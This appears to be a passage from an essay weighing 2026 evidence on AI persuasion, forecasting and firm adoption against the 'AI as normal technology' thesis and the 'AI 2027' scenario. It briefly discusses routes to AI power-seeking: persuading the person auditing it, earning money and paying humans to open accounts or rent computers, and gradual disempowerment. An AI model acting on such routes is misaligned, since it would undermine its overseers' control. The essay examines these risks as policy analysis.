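
In the first experiment, the AI moved opinions about one and a half times as far as elite debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none reliably beat the AI's average.

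Speed seems to explain most of the lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only matched the coached debaters. This is evidence against the reasoning behind the prediction, because speed mattered a great deal in a task where Narayanan and Kapoor expected it not to.

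### Does this refute the prediction?

Most of these results don't show whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests, because participants lose nothing by changing an answer on a scale. The last experiment came closer because it used real money. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising donations for Save the Children.

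Narayanan and Kapoor had explained before the new result came out why a test like this would not settle the matter. Discussing an earlier study in which participants could give a £20 bonus to charity, they pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. Their objection is fair, because a donor may be glad to have given the money, unlike someone who sends their savings to a swindler, and researchers can hardly run an experiment that swindles people out of their savings. The canvassers also had to work by text, which may not be how they persuade best.

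So the prediction still holds if we read it literally, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Someone can win a referendum by changing voters' minds about what their interests are, without persuading them to act against those interests. The same is true of a lobbyist trying to persuade a minister, or an AI system trying to persuade the person auditing it.

AI also doesn't need to be better than people to change politics, because it is much cheaper. At 14 minutes per conversation, a canvasser working eight hours without a break could talk to about 34 people a day, and would need about 29,000 working days to reach a million voters. An AI system only as good as the canvasser could hold thousands of conversations at once.

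There is much less evidence that this has already done harm on a large scale. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to converse with the public, but they tested what AI can do, not what those operations have achieved. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their September 2025 guide, nine months before the new results, that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

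People in an experiment have also agreed to read the messages, while voters can ignore a stranger who texts them. Rival campaigns can use AI too, which may cancel out some of the effect. The risk is greater where one side has much better AI, or where people already trust the chatbot and don't know that someone has instructed it to persuade them.

### AI against human forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to forecast about as well as AI because much of the error in any forecast comes from randomness in the world, which even perfect judgement can't remove. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average, while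 someone who says 60% scores 0.22. If good human forecasters are already that close to the limit, no AI can beat them by much.

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from top human forecasters on a regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

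One season's winner may have been lucky, and a tie doesn't establish a clear lead. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster calls such wins "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. The comment carries extra weight because the forecaster works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts. The human entrants also mostly compete alone, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams with tools.

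Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that trained teams with fairly simple tools could achieve nearly all the forecasting accuracy possible. This claim is still doubtful, again because of AI's speed. The same forecaster estimates that an AI model can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Human forecasters often rely on judgement because they don't have time to look everything up, but AI does. The best human forecasters now use AI for much of their research, so it is becoming hard to separate human forecasting from AI forecasting.

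AI has not shown the same skill at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems were significantly worse at these in tests about a year ago, and that experts think they still trail the best people. The gap matters for safety because a person or machine trying to gain power has to predict what will happen if they take a particular step.

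### How quickly firms are adopting AI

The adoption figures fit the essay better. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. It would reach 80% in nearly ten years if it kept rising by four points every eight months, or in a little over four years if it kept growing by the same proportion. Either would be quick compared with electricity, but a firm counts as a user long before it has reorganised its work around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this difference in their guide. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

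Programming is a harder test for their view, because programmers took up AI early and face few regulations. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) explain this by describing the job as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI shrinks the execution layer, but someone still has to decide what to build and deliver it to people who will rely on it.

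A simple calculation shows that this is plausible. If coding takes up 36% of the work, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast but speeds up nothing else, total output rises by about 30%. The pattern could end if AI sped up deciding and delivering by as much, because output would then rise by the full 180%. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that better capabilities alone won't get AI past those two layers, since they involve responsibility and knowledge of a particular organisation. This is probably their most important claim about jobs, and a few years of data from one industry can't settle it.

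### What the essay leaves open

Limiting what organisations let AI do won't be enough if capable systems can gain power in other ways, such as by earning money. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, had made about 6% since June on a $100,000 account with a prediction market. People own that account, and banks and exchanges check who their customers are, but a system that could earn money could also pay someone to open an account or rent computers for it. That person would be acting in their own interest, so the prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest wouldn't apply.

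AI could also speed up its own adoption. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity partly because people had to work out new layouts and train one another. An AI system that could learn a firm's procedures, rewrite its software and train its staff would remove some of that delay, and new firms built around AI could displace old ones that never adapt. Some obstacles would remain. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology for reasons other than a lack of intelligence.

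People may also hand over power to AI even if no single system is very capable. A comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that chief executives could defer to many narrow tools, even on strategy. That would be a form of gradual disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow harms of inequality, job losses and concentrated power would matter more than takeover if AI is normal, though they doubt that these harms would be existential.

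Average adoption is also a poor guide to how bad the worst single event could be. If 22% of firms use AI, that roughly indicates how far it has changed ordinary business, but a cyberattack needs only one group of attackers. The May 2026 essay largely accepts this in its concession about attackers, so the reasons for calm about jobs don't automatically apply to misuse. The original essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. That is a large omission from an argument about power, since armies are the organisations most likely to give AI dangerous tools on purpose.

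### Common ground with "AI 2027"

In the same month as the original essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then rapidly becomes superintelligent. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, later replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, arguing that evolution never pushed people to the limit of what is possible in forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their point, because human ability depends on tools and training as much as on biology, and better AI will improve human forecasters too.

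*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025) lists eleven points on which the two sides agree. Both think AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also think it possible that AI will outscore experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

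They also agree on much of the policy. They write that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right aims, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments that watch for any company secretly making very rapid progress. Their agreement, despite such different expectations, is a good sign that these measures don't depend on one forecast.

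The two groups still disagree about how long the normal period will last. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They think strong AGI would have to learn from experience in the real world, which would take time however capable the system was in the laboratory.

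Narayanan and Kapoor have admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is some evidence of such self-improvement, although people were still running the research. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's writings, includes an August 2026 essay that uses two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

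Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep rising, so a new record on a test would not refute their view. They say the normal technology view will have failed if someone builds strong AGI and puts it to use within the next decade.
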